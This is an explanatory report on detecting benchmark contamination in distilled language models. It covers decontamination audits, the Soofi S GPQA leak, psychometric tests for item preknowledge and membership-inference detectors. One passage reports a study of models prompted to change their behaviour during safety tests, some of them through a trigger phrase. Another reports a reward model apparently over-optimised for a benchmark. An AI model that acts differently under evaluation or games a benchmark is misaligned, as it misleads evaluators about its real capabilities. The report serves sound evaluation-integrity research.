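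The judge can choose from four kinds of contamination: copies, paraphrases, answer leakage and method leakage. In answer leakage, solving the training problem also produces the benchmark's answer, for example as an intermediate step. In method leakage, the same method solves both problems and only surface details or numbers differ. Method leakage includes close imitations, so the procedure could remove the problem about the baker's 40 rolls because it resembles the one about the ducks' 16 eggs, if the judge considered the resulting advantage serious enough.

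To measure how much the procedure misses, NVIDIA altered every question of GPQA Diamond and of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, in 49 ways. It mixed the altered questions with questions from similar benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of altered questions that n-grams, embeddings and the judge together recovered.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
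| Verbatim copy | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words left out | 67.1 | 55.3 |

On its own, the judge found 87.5 per cent of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1 per cent of the altered GPQA questions. It wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. With thresholds strict enough to avoid false alarms, embeddings alone found about half of the altered questions, and n-grams alone found about a quarter, mostly copies and light edits. Altered GPQA questions were harder to detect than Terminal-Bench ones because they are short and contain less distinctive text. Some misses are harmless, since a question that has lost most of its words may no longer teach the answer.

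In the real data, NVIDIA found and removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09 per cent of the total. They matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6 per cent of those checked. Exposure varied widely between benchmarks. More than two-thirds of the matched questions, 1,254, came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The mathematics benchmark MATH-500 had the highest proportion of matches, at a quarter of its problems. Eight benchmarks had none, most of them recent tests of agents or expert knowledge.

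Some of the removed MATH-500 examples were Chinese translations of the test problems. Others asked for a quantity derived from the original answer. If the answer to the test problem is a fraction, for instance, the training version might ask for the sum of its numerator and denominator. The two versions share almost no n-grams and have different final answers, but a student that learns to solve the training version can solve the test problem. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, appeared inside longer problems whose solutions included the benchmark answer as an intermediate step. Descriptions of Terminal-Bench tasks appeared almost word for word in training prompts for agents, with different file paths.

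The procedure has gaps, most of which NVIDIA acknowledges. The judge reads only the examples shortlisted by measures that use less compute. This matters more in practice than in the test, because a rewritten question in the real data has to stand out among roughly 23 million examples. If a question has very many rewritten versions, some may also remain in the data, since only the top candidates go to the judge. NVIDIA searched only problem statements, so it would miss a teacher's answer that happens to explain a GPQA question in response to an unrelated prompt. This matters for distillation because the student learns mainly from the answers. The audit also leaves out the earlier stage in which the two models learned from the probabilities of larger Nemotron models on a trillion tokens of text.

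### The Soofi S incident

The developers of Soofi S began searching their data for test items only after outsiders had found some there. A German consortium built the model, which has about 32 billion parameters, and trained it on roughly 27 trillion tokens. In the last main stage of training, called annealing, the developers lowered the learning rate and used their best data so that it would strongly influence the model. Any test items in that data would also have a strong influence.

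*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* explains in its revised version that the annealing data included QA-base, a collection meant to contain English and German paraphrases of the official training splits of 25 benchmarks. QA-base had 3.3 billion tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the annealing pool. The consortium disclosed the collection and compared it with similar material in the training data of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3.

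The program that assembled QA-base chose splits by name. GPQA's evaluation set was labeled "train", so the program added its questions, including the 198 of GPQA Diamond, to the material for paraphrasing and machine translation. Nobody checked whether the split was meant for training. The consortium gives this account of the cause and accepts responsibility for the missing check.

In July 2026, shortly after the release, people outside the project found the GPQA items in the published dataset. The consortium confirmed the finding and reviewed the rest of QA-base. The same mistake had also let in TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, whose only published splits are labelled "train" or "validation". The report contained no scores for these three benchmarks, but the consortium named them so that nobody would misread later results.

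The consortium then removed the scores on GPQA Diamond and its German version from all tables and figures, and recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison. It also withdrew the group of results that the first version had presented as held out, because the group included GPQA. It published a corrected QA-base and added notes about the incident to the dataset and model descriptions.

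### Why the training curves gave no warning

The developers regularly tested intermediate versions of the model during annealing. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4 per cent, which is 22 more correct answers out of 198. This gain is about three standard errors if the two sets of answers correlate at 0.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the rise was smooth, and over the same period the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, so an 11-point gain on GPQA looked normal.

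The curve is smooth because the developers shuffled all their sources together within each stage, so the student trained on the GPQA paraphrases a few at a time throughout annealing. A sudden jump would be more likely if a student trained on all the items in one block. Annealing also began with a switch to better data and a falling learning rate, which both tend to raise scores generally, so any early effect of the leak would have coincided with these improvements. A small jump would have been hard to see anyway, because each point on the curve has a standard error of more than 3 percentage points.

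The consortium concludes that inflation from diluted paraphrases can look exactly like real improvement on such curves, and says it never regarded the curves as a defence against contamination. The curves also can't show how much of the 11 points was inflation. Given the MMLU result, the model would plausibly have gained several points on GPQA anyway. To measure the difference, the consortium would have to repeat annealing without the GPQA items and compare the two models. This would be expensive, though repeating only the last part of annealing might give a rough answer.

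Publishing the dataset made the discovery possible. If the consortium had released only the model, as many developers do, outsiders would have had a plausible score and a smooth curve, but no way to run the n-gram and embedding searches described here.

### Whether the new screen would have caught it

To prevent a repeat, the consortium now checks every benchmark dataset against a list of permitted splits compiled from the original publications, and it searches the final training data for n-grams from its evaluation questions.

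The list of permitted splits addresses the cause and would have kept the GPQA questions out. But it works only for datasets the consortium knows are benchmarks. Soofi S also trained on large amounts of synthetic text from other developers, and the list would not keep out any test questions that a teacher model had reproduced in that text.

The n-gram search is supposed to cover that case, but it is weakest against the kind of text that caused the incident. QA-base consists of paraphrases and translations, and in NVIDIA's test n-grams recovered little beyond copies and light edits. A German version of a GPQA question shares almost no word sequences with the English original. The consortium's evaluation suite also included GPQA in German, but the search can still miss German matches because two independent translations of a sentence often differ every few words, which is enough to remove every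 long n-gram. The search may catch some paraphrases that keep a long technical phrase or a list of answer options. Adding an embedding search and a judge would catch many more, and would take moderate compute if the consortium applied them only to question-and-answer data.

### From search results to exposed and secure items

An evaluator who has searched the training data can label each benchmark item as exposed or secure and then compare the student's gains on the two groups. Mistakes in the labels make this comparison less sensitive. Suppose the student gained 20 points on a benchmark's 50 exposed items and 5 points on its 50 secure ones. The item-specific gain is the difference, 15 points. If the search finds only 30 of the exposed items, the other 20 end up in the secure group and raise its average gain to 9.3 points. The evaluator then measures an item-specific gain of only 10.7 points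 and overestimates how much the student improved on items it hadn't seen.

If memory of the items explains a gain, the gain should tend to be larger on items with more copies or closer wording in the training data. An evaluator can check this by recording how much exposure the student had to each item, not just whether it had any. But the exposed items aren't a random sample. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data. A student would therefore score higher on the exposed problems even if the duplicates had taught it nothing, so a fair comparison has to account for item difficulty.

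## Item preknowledge: comparing answers to exposed and secure questions

Item response theory can make that adjustment. Testing programmes use it to look for item preknowledge, where a test taker had access to some of the items in advance. They estimate the person's ability separately from the exposed items and the secure ones, then test whether the two estimates differ by more than chance. An evaluator can do the same with a student model.

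### The signed likelihood ratio test

Sinharay (2017), in *Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Likelihood Ratio Test and Score Test*, suggested a test of this kind. It compares how well one ability explains all the answers with how well two separate abilities explain them:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every item from reference models.
2. Write down the likelihood, which is the probability of the student's exact pattern of answers if its ability is θ. With x = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L(θ) = Π P_i(θ)^x_i × (1 − P_i(θ))^(1 − x_i).
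3. Find the ability that makes the answers most likely, first for all items together (θ̂), then for the exposed items alone (θ̂_E) and the secure items alone (θ̂_S).
4. Compute Λ = 2 [ln L_E(θ̂_E) + ln L_S(θ̂_S) − ln L(θ̂)].
5. Take R = √Λ if θ̂_E is larger than θ̂_S, and R = −√Λ otherwise.

Λ is never negative, because two abilities always fit at least as well as one. To see how large it can get by chance, treat each log-likelihood as a parabola around its peak, which is accurate when there are many items:

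ln L_E(θ) ≈ ln L_E(θ̂_E) − ½ I_E (θ − θ̂_E)²

The secure items have the same formula with S in place of E. I_E and I_S are the total information that each set provides about ability. The best single ability is then the average of θ̂_E and θ̂_S, weighted by information, and substituting it into step 4 gives

Λ ≈ (θ̂_E − θ̂_S)² / (1/I_E + 1/I_S)

Each ability estimate has a variance of about 1/I, so the denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, and R is roughly that difference divided by its standard error. If a student has the same ability on both sets of questions, R follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.645 5 per cent of the time. In Sinharay's simulations, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level, and the test detected more preknowledge than an existing statistic.

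Suppose a benchmark has 200 equally hard items, 50 exposed and 150 secure. A student gets 40 of the exposed items right and 75 of the secure ones. With equally hard items, the best-fitting probabilities are simply the shares of right answers, which are 0.8, 0.5 and, for all the items together, 115/200 = 0.575. Then

ln L_E = 40 ln 0.8 + 10 ln 0.2 = −25.02

ln L_S = 75 ln 0.5 + 75 ln 0.5 = −103.97

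ln L = 115 ln 0.575 + 85 ln 0.425 = −136.37

Λ = 2 × (−25.02 − 103.97 + 136.37) = 14.76

R = √14.76 = 3.84

A student with the same ability on both sets of questions would score this high about once in 16,000 tests. *R/detect-pk.R*, the source code of a preknowledge detector for the statistical language R, also includes two similar tests. The Wald test divides the difference in ability by its standard error and gives 4.2 here. The score test measures how far the answers on each set differ from what a single ability predicts and gives 3.7.

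### A statistic of zero

Now suppose the student gets 120 of the 150 secure items right. It scores 80 per cent on both sets, so R is 0. The student may have become better at the skill, or it may have learned a trick that works only on this benchmark. Its teacher may also have trained on all 200 items, including the 150 assumed to be secure. The test can't distinguish these cases, because it responds only to item-specific gain.

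The experiments with rewritten murder mysteries show that this can hide a large score increase. If each Qwen3-8B student had answered each of the 250 mysteries once and all were equally hard, R would be about 7.7 for the student that trained on exact copies of half the mysteries, but only 0.8 for the one that trained on semantic duplicates. The student that trained on semantic duplicates still outscored the clean student by about 10 points or more on both halves.

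### Posterior shift and predictive checking

Other methods compare the same two sets of answers differently. Belov's posterior shift uses the whole range of plausible abilities instead of the single best estimate. After seeing the answers to one set of items, an evaluator can assign a probability to every possible ability, called the posterior distribution. The statistic is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posteriors from the secure and the exposed items:

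D = Σ P(θ | secure) × ln [P(θ | secure) / P(θ | exposed)]

D is zero if the two distributions are identical. With normal approximations, it is about 8.1 in the worked example. It would still be about 0.2 if the student had scored 50 per cent on both sets, because 50 items leave more uncertainty about ability than 150 do. According to *Which Statistic Should Be Used to Detect Item Preknowledge*, Belov found that posterior shift performed better on average than seven other statistics. But an evaluator needs simulations or a comparison group to know what value of D is suspicious, whereas the distribution of R is known in advance.

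*Detecting Candidate Preknowledge of Items Using A Predictive Checking Method* (Wang, 2016) proposed predicting the score on the exposed items from the answers to the secure ones. The evaluator draws many plausible abilities from the posterior given the secure answers, simulates answers to the exposed items for each, and counts how often the simulated score is at least as high as the real one. In the worked example, about 95 per cent of simulated scores would fall between 17 and 33 out of 50, so a real score of 40 would stand out. The method allows for uncertainty about the student's ability, which helps when there are few secure items. It also needs no theory of how preknowledge affects the answers.

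Wang compared predictive checking with the likelihood ratio test and an adapted posterior shift in a simulated adaptive test with 20 secure items and 40 suspect ones. Test takers with preknowledge knew some of the hardest suspect items and always answered them correctly. The table shows the percentage of these test takers each method detected at a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Ability is measured in standard deviations from the average.

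| Suspect items known in advance | Ability | Predictive checking | Likelihood ratio | Posterior shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | −2 | 44 | 40 | 32 |
| 20 per cent | 0 | 31 | 30 | 26 |
| 20 per cent | 2 | 15 | 22 | 16 |
| 40 per cent | −2 | 94 | 89 | 86 |
| 40 per cent | 0 | 75 | 78 | 72 |
| 40 per cent | 2 | 35 | 44 | 29 |

Detection depends less on the choice of method than on the test taker's ability and the share of suspect items they knew. Strong test takers are hard to catch because they would have got most of the items right anyway. The likelihood ratio test seems to do best with them, but its false-alarm rate at that ability was somewhat above 5 per cent. When test takers knew only 10 per cent of the suspect items, no method detected more than 22 per cent of these test takers at any ability.

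Detection also weakens when some of the suspect items never leaked. In another of Wang's simulations, with 20 secure and 20 suspect items, a leak raised the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points. Predictive checking detected 93 per cent of test takers of average ability when all the suspect items had leaked, but 46 per cent when only 12 had.

Preknowledge is also harder to detect in weak test takers on multiple-choice tests. When Wang estimated the items with a model that includes a guessing floor, all three methods lost power at the lowest abilities, posterior shift most of all, because a right answer that may be a guess reveals less about ability. If a small student model scores near 25 per cent on GPQA's secure items, the level expected from guessing, that score provides little measure of ability to compare with its exposed score.

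### The optimal index

An evaluator who knows exactly how preknowledge affects answers can use a better test than any of these, the optimal index of Drasgow, Levine and Zickar (1996). It divides the likelihood of the answers under a model of preknowledge by their likelihood under the ordinary model. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more cases.

A simple model of preknowledge, of the kind used in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020), assumes that anyone who has seen an item gets it right. If m is the probability that the test taker remembers an exposed item, then

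P(correct) = m + (1 − m) P(θ)

In the worked example, the index can give strong evidence of preknowledge, but the result depends on the assumed value of m. The student's ability is fixed at the level estimated from the secure items, so P(θ) = 0.5. With m = 0.6, the predicted score on exposed items is 80 per cent, which matches the student's actual score, and its answers are about 15,000 times as likely with preknowledge as without. If an evaluator instead assumes nearly perfect memory, with m = 0.95, the predicted score is 97.5 per cent, and the student's ten wrong answers make the data about 26 times as likely without preknowledge as with it.

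*The Lack of Robustness of a Statistic Based on the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* makes the same criticism of the index using real test data. For a student model, m could be almost anything, because it depends on how often the items occurred in training, how closely they matched the test's wording and how large the student is. A related Bayesian method by McLeod and colleagues updates the odds of preknowledge after every answer. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* reports that, on a 28-item test with 15 compromised items, the method detected 80 per cent of cases and cleared 97 per cent of honest test takers. This method also needs a model of how memory works.

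### Gated models for mixed groups

The methods so far assess one test taker at a time, using item difficulties estimated beforehand. Shu, Henson and Luecht's deterministic gated model (2013) estimates item difficulties and abilities together, from a group in which some members had preknowledge. It gives each test taker a true ability θ_t and a "cheating ability" θ_c. Answers to secure items always depend on θ_t, while answers to exposed items depend on whichever ability is higher. The usual rule flags a test taker if the probability that θ_c is higher than θ_t exceeds 0.9.

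This seems well suited to public benchmarks, which many of the available models may have been exposed to, but it needs large groups of test takers. Wang reports that in the statistical model's original simulations, with 2,000 test takers and 40 items, it correctly cleared more than 96 per cent of honest test takers. Detection got worse as preknowledge became more common, because the leaked answers distorted the estimated difficulties.

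Results for smaller groups are much less encouraging. Severo, Silva-Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy*, simulated examinations with 200 students and 100 items, of which 20 were reused. When 5 per cent of students had preknowledge and gained a lot from it, the model detected 70 per cent of them but also flagged 22 per cent of honest students. Only 15 per cent of flagged students had preknowledge, compared with 99 per cent when 70 per cent of all students had it.

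In six real anatomy examinations, the model flagged at most 3.4 per cent of students, far below the 22 per cent false-alarm rate in the simulation, so the simulated error rates may not apply to real examinations. An evaluator of language models would have a group of models closer in size to 200 than to 2,000, and probably wouldn't know in advance how many of them had been exposed to the items.

### Response times, and what could replace them

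People who already know a question tend to answer it quickly, so computer-based tests can use response times as further evidence. In the usual model, the logarithm of the time a person takes is the item's typical log time minus the person's speed, plus random variation. *R/detect-pk.R* estimates speed separately from exposed and secure items and computes a signed statistic R_T in the same way as R. It then combines the two:

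C = max(R, 0)² + max(R_T, 0)²

Only deviations in the suspicious direction count. If R and R_T are both 1.5, each alone has a p-value of 0.067, above the usual 0.05 threshold, but together they have a p-value of 0.043. In *Detecting examinees with item pre-knowledge in computer based large-scale assessment*, Demirkaya (2022) developed two similar tests for cases where investigators are unsure which items leaked, and found them as powerful as the existing combined test. Adding a third kind of evidence, how often people return to a question, improved detection when the leaked items were known.

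The number of tokens a model writes while reasoning is a closer equivalent to human response time than elapsed time, which depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. An evaluator could estimate the typical length for each item from reference models, then test whether the student reasons more briefly on exposed items. Comparing items within one student cancels out any general habit of short or long answers. But a student trained on a teacher's long worked solution may reproduce all of it, so remembering an item needn't shorten the reasoning. The length of the final answer doesn't help on a multiple-choice test if every answer is a single letter.

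Token probabilities are more promising. Two students may both answer an item correctly, but one that gives the right option a probability of 99 per cent is more likely to have seen the item than one that gives it 40 per cent. In experiments with copies of the MATH test set, Schaeffer and colleagues detected contamination in the probabilities even when there was too little to change the scores. An evaluator could compare the log-probability of the right answer on exposed and secure items, after subtracting the average for reference models.

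This method needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It is also harder to apply to reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer depends on whatever reasoning precedes it. Before relying on either reasoning length or probabilities, an evaluator would have to measure the false-alarm rate on models that haven't been exposed to the items.

### Person-fit statistics applied to language models

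Person-fit statistics ask a broader question, namely whether a pattern of answers is plausible for any single ability. The most common one, l_z, compares the log-likelihood l of the answers with its expected value at the estimated ability:

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

A test taker who misses easy items but gets hard ones right has a very negative l_z. The evaluator can compute l_z without knowing which items leaked, but leaving that out loses a lot of information. In the worked example, l_z is exactly zero because all the items are equally hard, so all answer patterns with the same total are equally likely. Person-fit statistics can therefore detect preknowledge only if the leaked items differ in difficulty or discrimination from those the student gets wrong.

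The largest application to language models is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, in which Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted two-parameter models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They then prompted models to behave more cautiously than usual during a test and checked whether l_z detected the change. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, l_z flagged 90 per cent of runs in which the model changed its behaviour only in its weakest category of harm, and 97 per cent of runs in which a trigger phrase set off the change. It flagged only 35 per cent of runs in which the model became more cautious on every item.

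The direction of the change and the type of test differ from those in preknowledge, but the limitation is the same. A model that changes equally on all items looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore compared the model's estimated ability on a 40-item test with its earlier estimate. That comparison caught 84 per cent of the uniform changes, and the two tests together caught 94 to 97 per cent of runs of every kind. For a distilled student, the corresponding check compares its ability before and after training. This would show that the score rose on all items, but not whether the rise reflects a real skill.

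Land and Bikel looked at items whose official answer was probably wrong. A stronger model should agree with the answer key less often on these items, so better ability can't easily explain high agreement. On tests of which answer is better, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model that rates other models' answers), agreed with 78 per cent of these keys, compared with an average of 38 per cent for its peers. It had trained on 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets that overlap the sources of these benchmarks.

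The most obvious explanation is that the model had been trained on some of the test items. Land and Bikel note that its developers may instead have over-optimised it for the benchmark, for instance by using synthetic data shaped by public tests, and that its answers alone can't be used to tell which happened. An evaluator could apply the same check to a distilled student if the benchmark has enough wrong answer keys. The check would be most useful when R is near zero, since a student with real capability gains should give the wrong keyed answers less often.

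### Whether the assumptions hold for language models

A large R is evidence of preknowledge only if four assumptions hold. The evaluator must know which items are exposed, and must have estimated their difficulty from models that hadn't been exposed to them. The student's answers must be independent of each other once its ability is taken into account, and the exposed items must not be unusual in some other way.

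Even testing programmes rarely know for certain which items were exposed. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) analyses a licensing examination whose organisers believed that 64 of 170 items had leaked, and cautions that the organisers may have missed some. Evaluators usually have to infer the exposed set by searching the training data. If a search in the worked example finds only 30 of the 50 exposed items, and the student got 24 of those 30 right, the other 20 are wrongly counted as secure and R falls from 3.8 to 2.8. If the student learned the answers from a teacher that had trained on the whole benchmark, there are no secure items, and R gives no information about the leak.

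The assumption about difficulty is probably the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the reference models have also seen the 50 exposed items and score 70 per cent on them, against 50 per cent on the secure ones. The student's 80 per cent is then less unusual, and R falls to 1.4, below the 5 per cent threshold. Models released before the benchmark was published avoid this problem, but there may be few of them, and they may be too weak to show how hard the items are.

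Using people's answers instead would introduce other errors. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a language model role-played human respondents on 14 items that people had already answered. On 12 of them, its answers were more predictable than the human scale allows for. Relative to the other items, two about malware were 1.8 units of ability harder for the model than for people. Role-play differs from taking a test, but gaps of that size would badly distort a comparison between exposed and secure items.

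Small reference groups also make the estimates unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and estimated the item parameters separately in each half. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28 per cent of that discrimination in the other. Adding a penalty on extreme values raised this to 68 per cent. They also found that discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so the simpler Rasch model, which treats it as constant, didn't fit.

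Answers aren't independent when several items rely on the same fact, passage or template, because a student that gets one right tends to get the others right too. The 200 answers then contain less information than the formula assumes, and R comes out too large. In Miller's example of mathematics problems translated into several languages, accounting for these links nearly doubled the standard error. The same correction would reduce an R of 3.8 to about 2. Most benchmarks don't repeat their questions so directly, but an evaluator should at least group items that share a source.

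Exposed items are unusual if, for example, most of them are about chemistry and the student's training data happened to include a lot of good chemistry. The student would then do better on the exposed items without remembering any. Differences of this kind are common. Land and Bikel estimated each model's ability separately on different parts of their benchmarks. A reward model's ability on one part typically differed from its own average by 0.2 to 0.5 units, which Land and Bikel attribute to specialisation in particular formats.

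If an honest student were 0.5 units better on the exposed topics in the worked example, R would average about 1.5 and the test would flag it nearly half the time. Larger benchmarks make this worse, because the standard error shrinks while the difference in topics stays the same. With four times as many items, R would average about 3.

An evaluator can reduce this risk by computing R for many models that weren't trained on the exposed items and setting the threshold from the spread of their results instead of the normal distribution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did something similar when they set their l_z threshold at the 10th percentile of 171 models. The student before distillation is an especially useful comparison because it shares many of the trained student's strengths and weaknesses. If its R was already 1.5, most of that figure did not come from the distillation data.

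## Item compromise: finding out which questions have leaked

A test item is compromised when it has leaked to some test takers. A testing programme with no reliable list of compromised items must identify them from the answers. An evaluator has the same problem with a student model whose developer keeps the training data private.

### Items that become easier over time

In an examination that runs all year, more people answer an item correctly once it starts to circulate. The share of right answers also rises when stronger candidates take the test, so the programme has to compare it with what the candidates' abilities predict. A simple version of the calculation takes the most recent test takers and computes

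Z = (X − Σ P(θ_j)) / √(Σ P(θ_j)(1 − P(θ_j)))

where X is the number who got the item right and P(θ_j) is test taker j's chance of a right answer under the item response model. Suppose 100 people each have a 50 per cent chance. The expected number of right answers is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. If 30 of them have seen the item and all answer it correctly, while the other 70 get half right, X is 65 and Z is 3. If only 10 have seen it, Z is 1 and nobody would notice.

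In sequential monitoring, the programme repeats this kind of calculation as new answers arrive and flags an item when the result passes a cut-off. The cut-off has to be strict, because a programme that checks 500 items weekly with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would flag about 25 sound items every week.

*Test fraud* (2022), a University of Delaware study, tried sequential monitoring on two real examinations with items known to have leaked. It found no cut-off that detected the leaked items reliably while keeping false alarms low, whether few or many items had leaked. Whole schools sat these examinations together, so an item seemed to become easier whenever a strong school took it. Leaks may also have distorted the ability estimates the method relies on. Comparing each person's ability on exposed and secure items was more useful, provided that not too many items had leaked, but this comparison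 requires knowing which items were exposed.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to models in order of release. However, all the items in a public benchmark may become easier together, which looks the same as rising ability, so monitoring could find only items that had leaked more than the others.

Comparing groups of models, such as students of one teacher and unrelated models, avoids some of this difficulty. An item shows differential functioning if two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. If 16 of 20 students answer an item correctly, against 10 of 20 unrelated models of the same ability, the difference is about two standard errors. That is weak evidence when a benchmark has hundreds of items, and students of one teacher aren't independent test takers. The difference may also arise because the teacher is good at that topic.

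### Fast answers and shared mistakes

Response times can make a small leak easier to find. In *A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise*, van der Linden and Belov (2023) select the test takers who answered an item suspiciously fast and count how many got it right. If the item hasn't leaked, this count follows a compound binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes when each person has a different chance of success.

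In the examples with real data, the test detected nearly every compromised item that was difficult and discriminating, even when no more than 10 people had preknowledge of it. For easier, less discriminating items, it needed about 20. A simplified calculation shows why difficulty matters. If ten fast test takers each have a 20 per cent chance of answering a hard item correctly, all ten will be right by luck about once in 10 million times. If each has an 80 per cent chance on an easy item, all ten will be right 11 per cent of the time, and 20 people will all be right about 1 per cent of the time.

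Language models have no reliable equivalent of a suspiciously fast answer, but evaluators can compare the models' wrong answers. Gorney, Wollack and colleagues (2023), in *Using Item Scores and Distractors to Detect Item Compromise and Preknowledge*, use both whether a person answered correctly and, if not, which wrong option they chose. If a leaked answer key contains a mistake, for instance, the people who memorised it will choose the same wrong option.

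A student trained on its teacher's answers to test questions may copy the teacher's mistakes too. Suppose both models miss the same 60 four-option questions. If the three wrong options were equally tempting, the models would choose the same wrong option on about 20 by chance, so agreement on 45 would be striking. But wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and a student can pick up its teacher's misconceptions from unrelated text. Agreement is therefore evidence of a leak only if it is higher on the suspected items than on secure ones, or higher than between the teacher and its other students.

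### Detectors for language models

Machine-learning researchers have developed detectors that look for signs that a model was trained on a particular text. The table compares four kinds. Its last two columns combine experimental results with inferences from how each method works.

| Detector | What it measures | Access needed | After paraphrasing | In a distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based membership inference | How predictable the item is to the model | Token probabilities, and usually items known to be unseen | Weaker | Fairly good on some students, near chance on others |
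| Order test | Whether the model prefers the benchmark's published order | Token probabilities | Probably fails unless the order survives | Probably fails if the developer shuffled the data |
| CoDeC | Whether seeing another item from the benchmark lowers the model's confidence | Token probabilities | Works | Probably works if the student trained on benchmark-like text |
| Verbatim continuation | Whether the model writes out items missing from its input | Text output and control over when it stops | Fails | Mostly fails, unless the student's base model had memorised the items |

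Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest method uses the model's loss on the text:

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(token t | earlier tokens)

A low loss means the text is predictable to the model, perhaps because the model trained on it. But a short, conventional question is predictable to any good model. A variant called Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, such as the lowest 20 per cent, because unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives very low probability. Other variants use a second model to correct for how predictable the text is in general.

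These signals are noisy for single items. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) explains that dataset-level methods therefore add up weak signals from many items and compare the total with that of a set the model hasn't seen. Detection is even harder when only a model's text output is available. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that results differed between models, and that the false-positive rate was sometimes higher than the true-positive rate.

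### Tests on distilled reasoning models

*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a further difficulty with distilled students. The student trained on a question followed by the teacher's long worked answer. An auditor has the question but not the worked answer, so they can't compute the loss on most of the text the student learned from.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors in this situation. They trained students on half the questions in six benchmarks, including GPQA and several mathematics tests, using answers from a stronger reasoning model. Because the auditor wouldn't have those answers, the detectors worked from eight responses the student wrote to each question.

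The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen exposed item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. When the student started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the loss-type detectors averaged about 73 per cent. LiRA, which compares the student with a reference model, reached 89 per cent. Training on the test questions had raised the average benchmark score by 8.8 points on top of the gain from clean reasoning data.

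When the student was already an advanced reasoning model, almost all the detectors performed close to chance, even though its scores rose a lot. Training on half of a benchmark had also made the student more confident on the other half. These detectors rely on a difference between exposed and secure items, so they can detect little when training affects both alike. The scores of the students trained on murder mysteries showed the same pattern.

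A negative result from these detectors isn't evidence that a reasoning student is uncontaminated. Developers who want to hide a leak can also make most detectors less reliable.

### How many items an audit needs

A detector may find nothing because there was no leak or because it had little chance of finding one. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, separate the two by calculating the power of an audit in advance. They define a detector's efficacy e as the difference between its average scores for exposed and clean items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores for clean items. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a leak at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, an audit needs roughly

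m = (2.486 / (α e))²

items, where α is the share of the benchmark that leaked. The number 2.486 is the sum of the normal quantiles for 95 and 80 per cent. Halving the share that leaked quadruples the number of items required.

If a detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for leaked and unleaked items, an AUROC of 73 per cent corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.9. Detecting a leak of 10 per cent would then take nearly 800 items. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so about a fifth of them would have to be exposed for the audit to detect the leak. At an AUROC of 53 per cent, the efficacy falls to 0.11, and the audit would lack the planned power even if every question had leaked.

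These figures assume that the auditor already knows the scores of clean items. The formula is also only a rough guide. Efficacy carried over well from the calibration data to new items, but the sample sizes the formula prescribed were unreliable in all nine settings that passed the researchers' validity checks. Simulating the actual test gave safer, larger sample sizes. Shihab and colleagues also cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues in which only 201 of 335 audits, or 60 per cent, reached the right conclusion.

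To compare forms of exposure, Shihab and colleagues further trained a 160-million-parameter model on four copies each of 200 items from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. They used five random seeds and paired each run with a clean one. Exact copies left the strongest trace, followed by paraphrases and then copies with shuffled words. The apparent trace from training on answers without their questions was drift that also occurred in the clean runs. A student that trains only on a teacher's solutions may therefore be especially hard to detect, although this evidence is limited to one small model and four copies of each item.

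Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, found a similar decline for Min-K%. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of leaks found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.95 for exact copies, 0.61 for paraphrases and 0.23 for training data that only resembled the benchmark. Mehta doesn't name the model tested, so the order of the scores is more useful than their exact values.

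### The order test and CoDeC

Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that needs no unseen items. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as comparing the model's loss on a benchmark in its published order with its loss in random orders. If the order of the items carries no information, a model that has never seen the benchmark is no more likely to have a low loss on the published order than on a random one. With 99 random orders, the published order would have the lowest loss for such a model in only 1 test in 100.

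A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on the benchmark file, but a negative result means little because the test can succeed only if the items stayed together in training. If a developer asks a teacher to paraphrase questions one at a time and then shuffles the results, the order is usually lost. The developers of Soofi S shuffled their sources this way, so the order test would probably have missed the GPQA paraphrases in their data.

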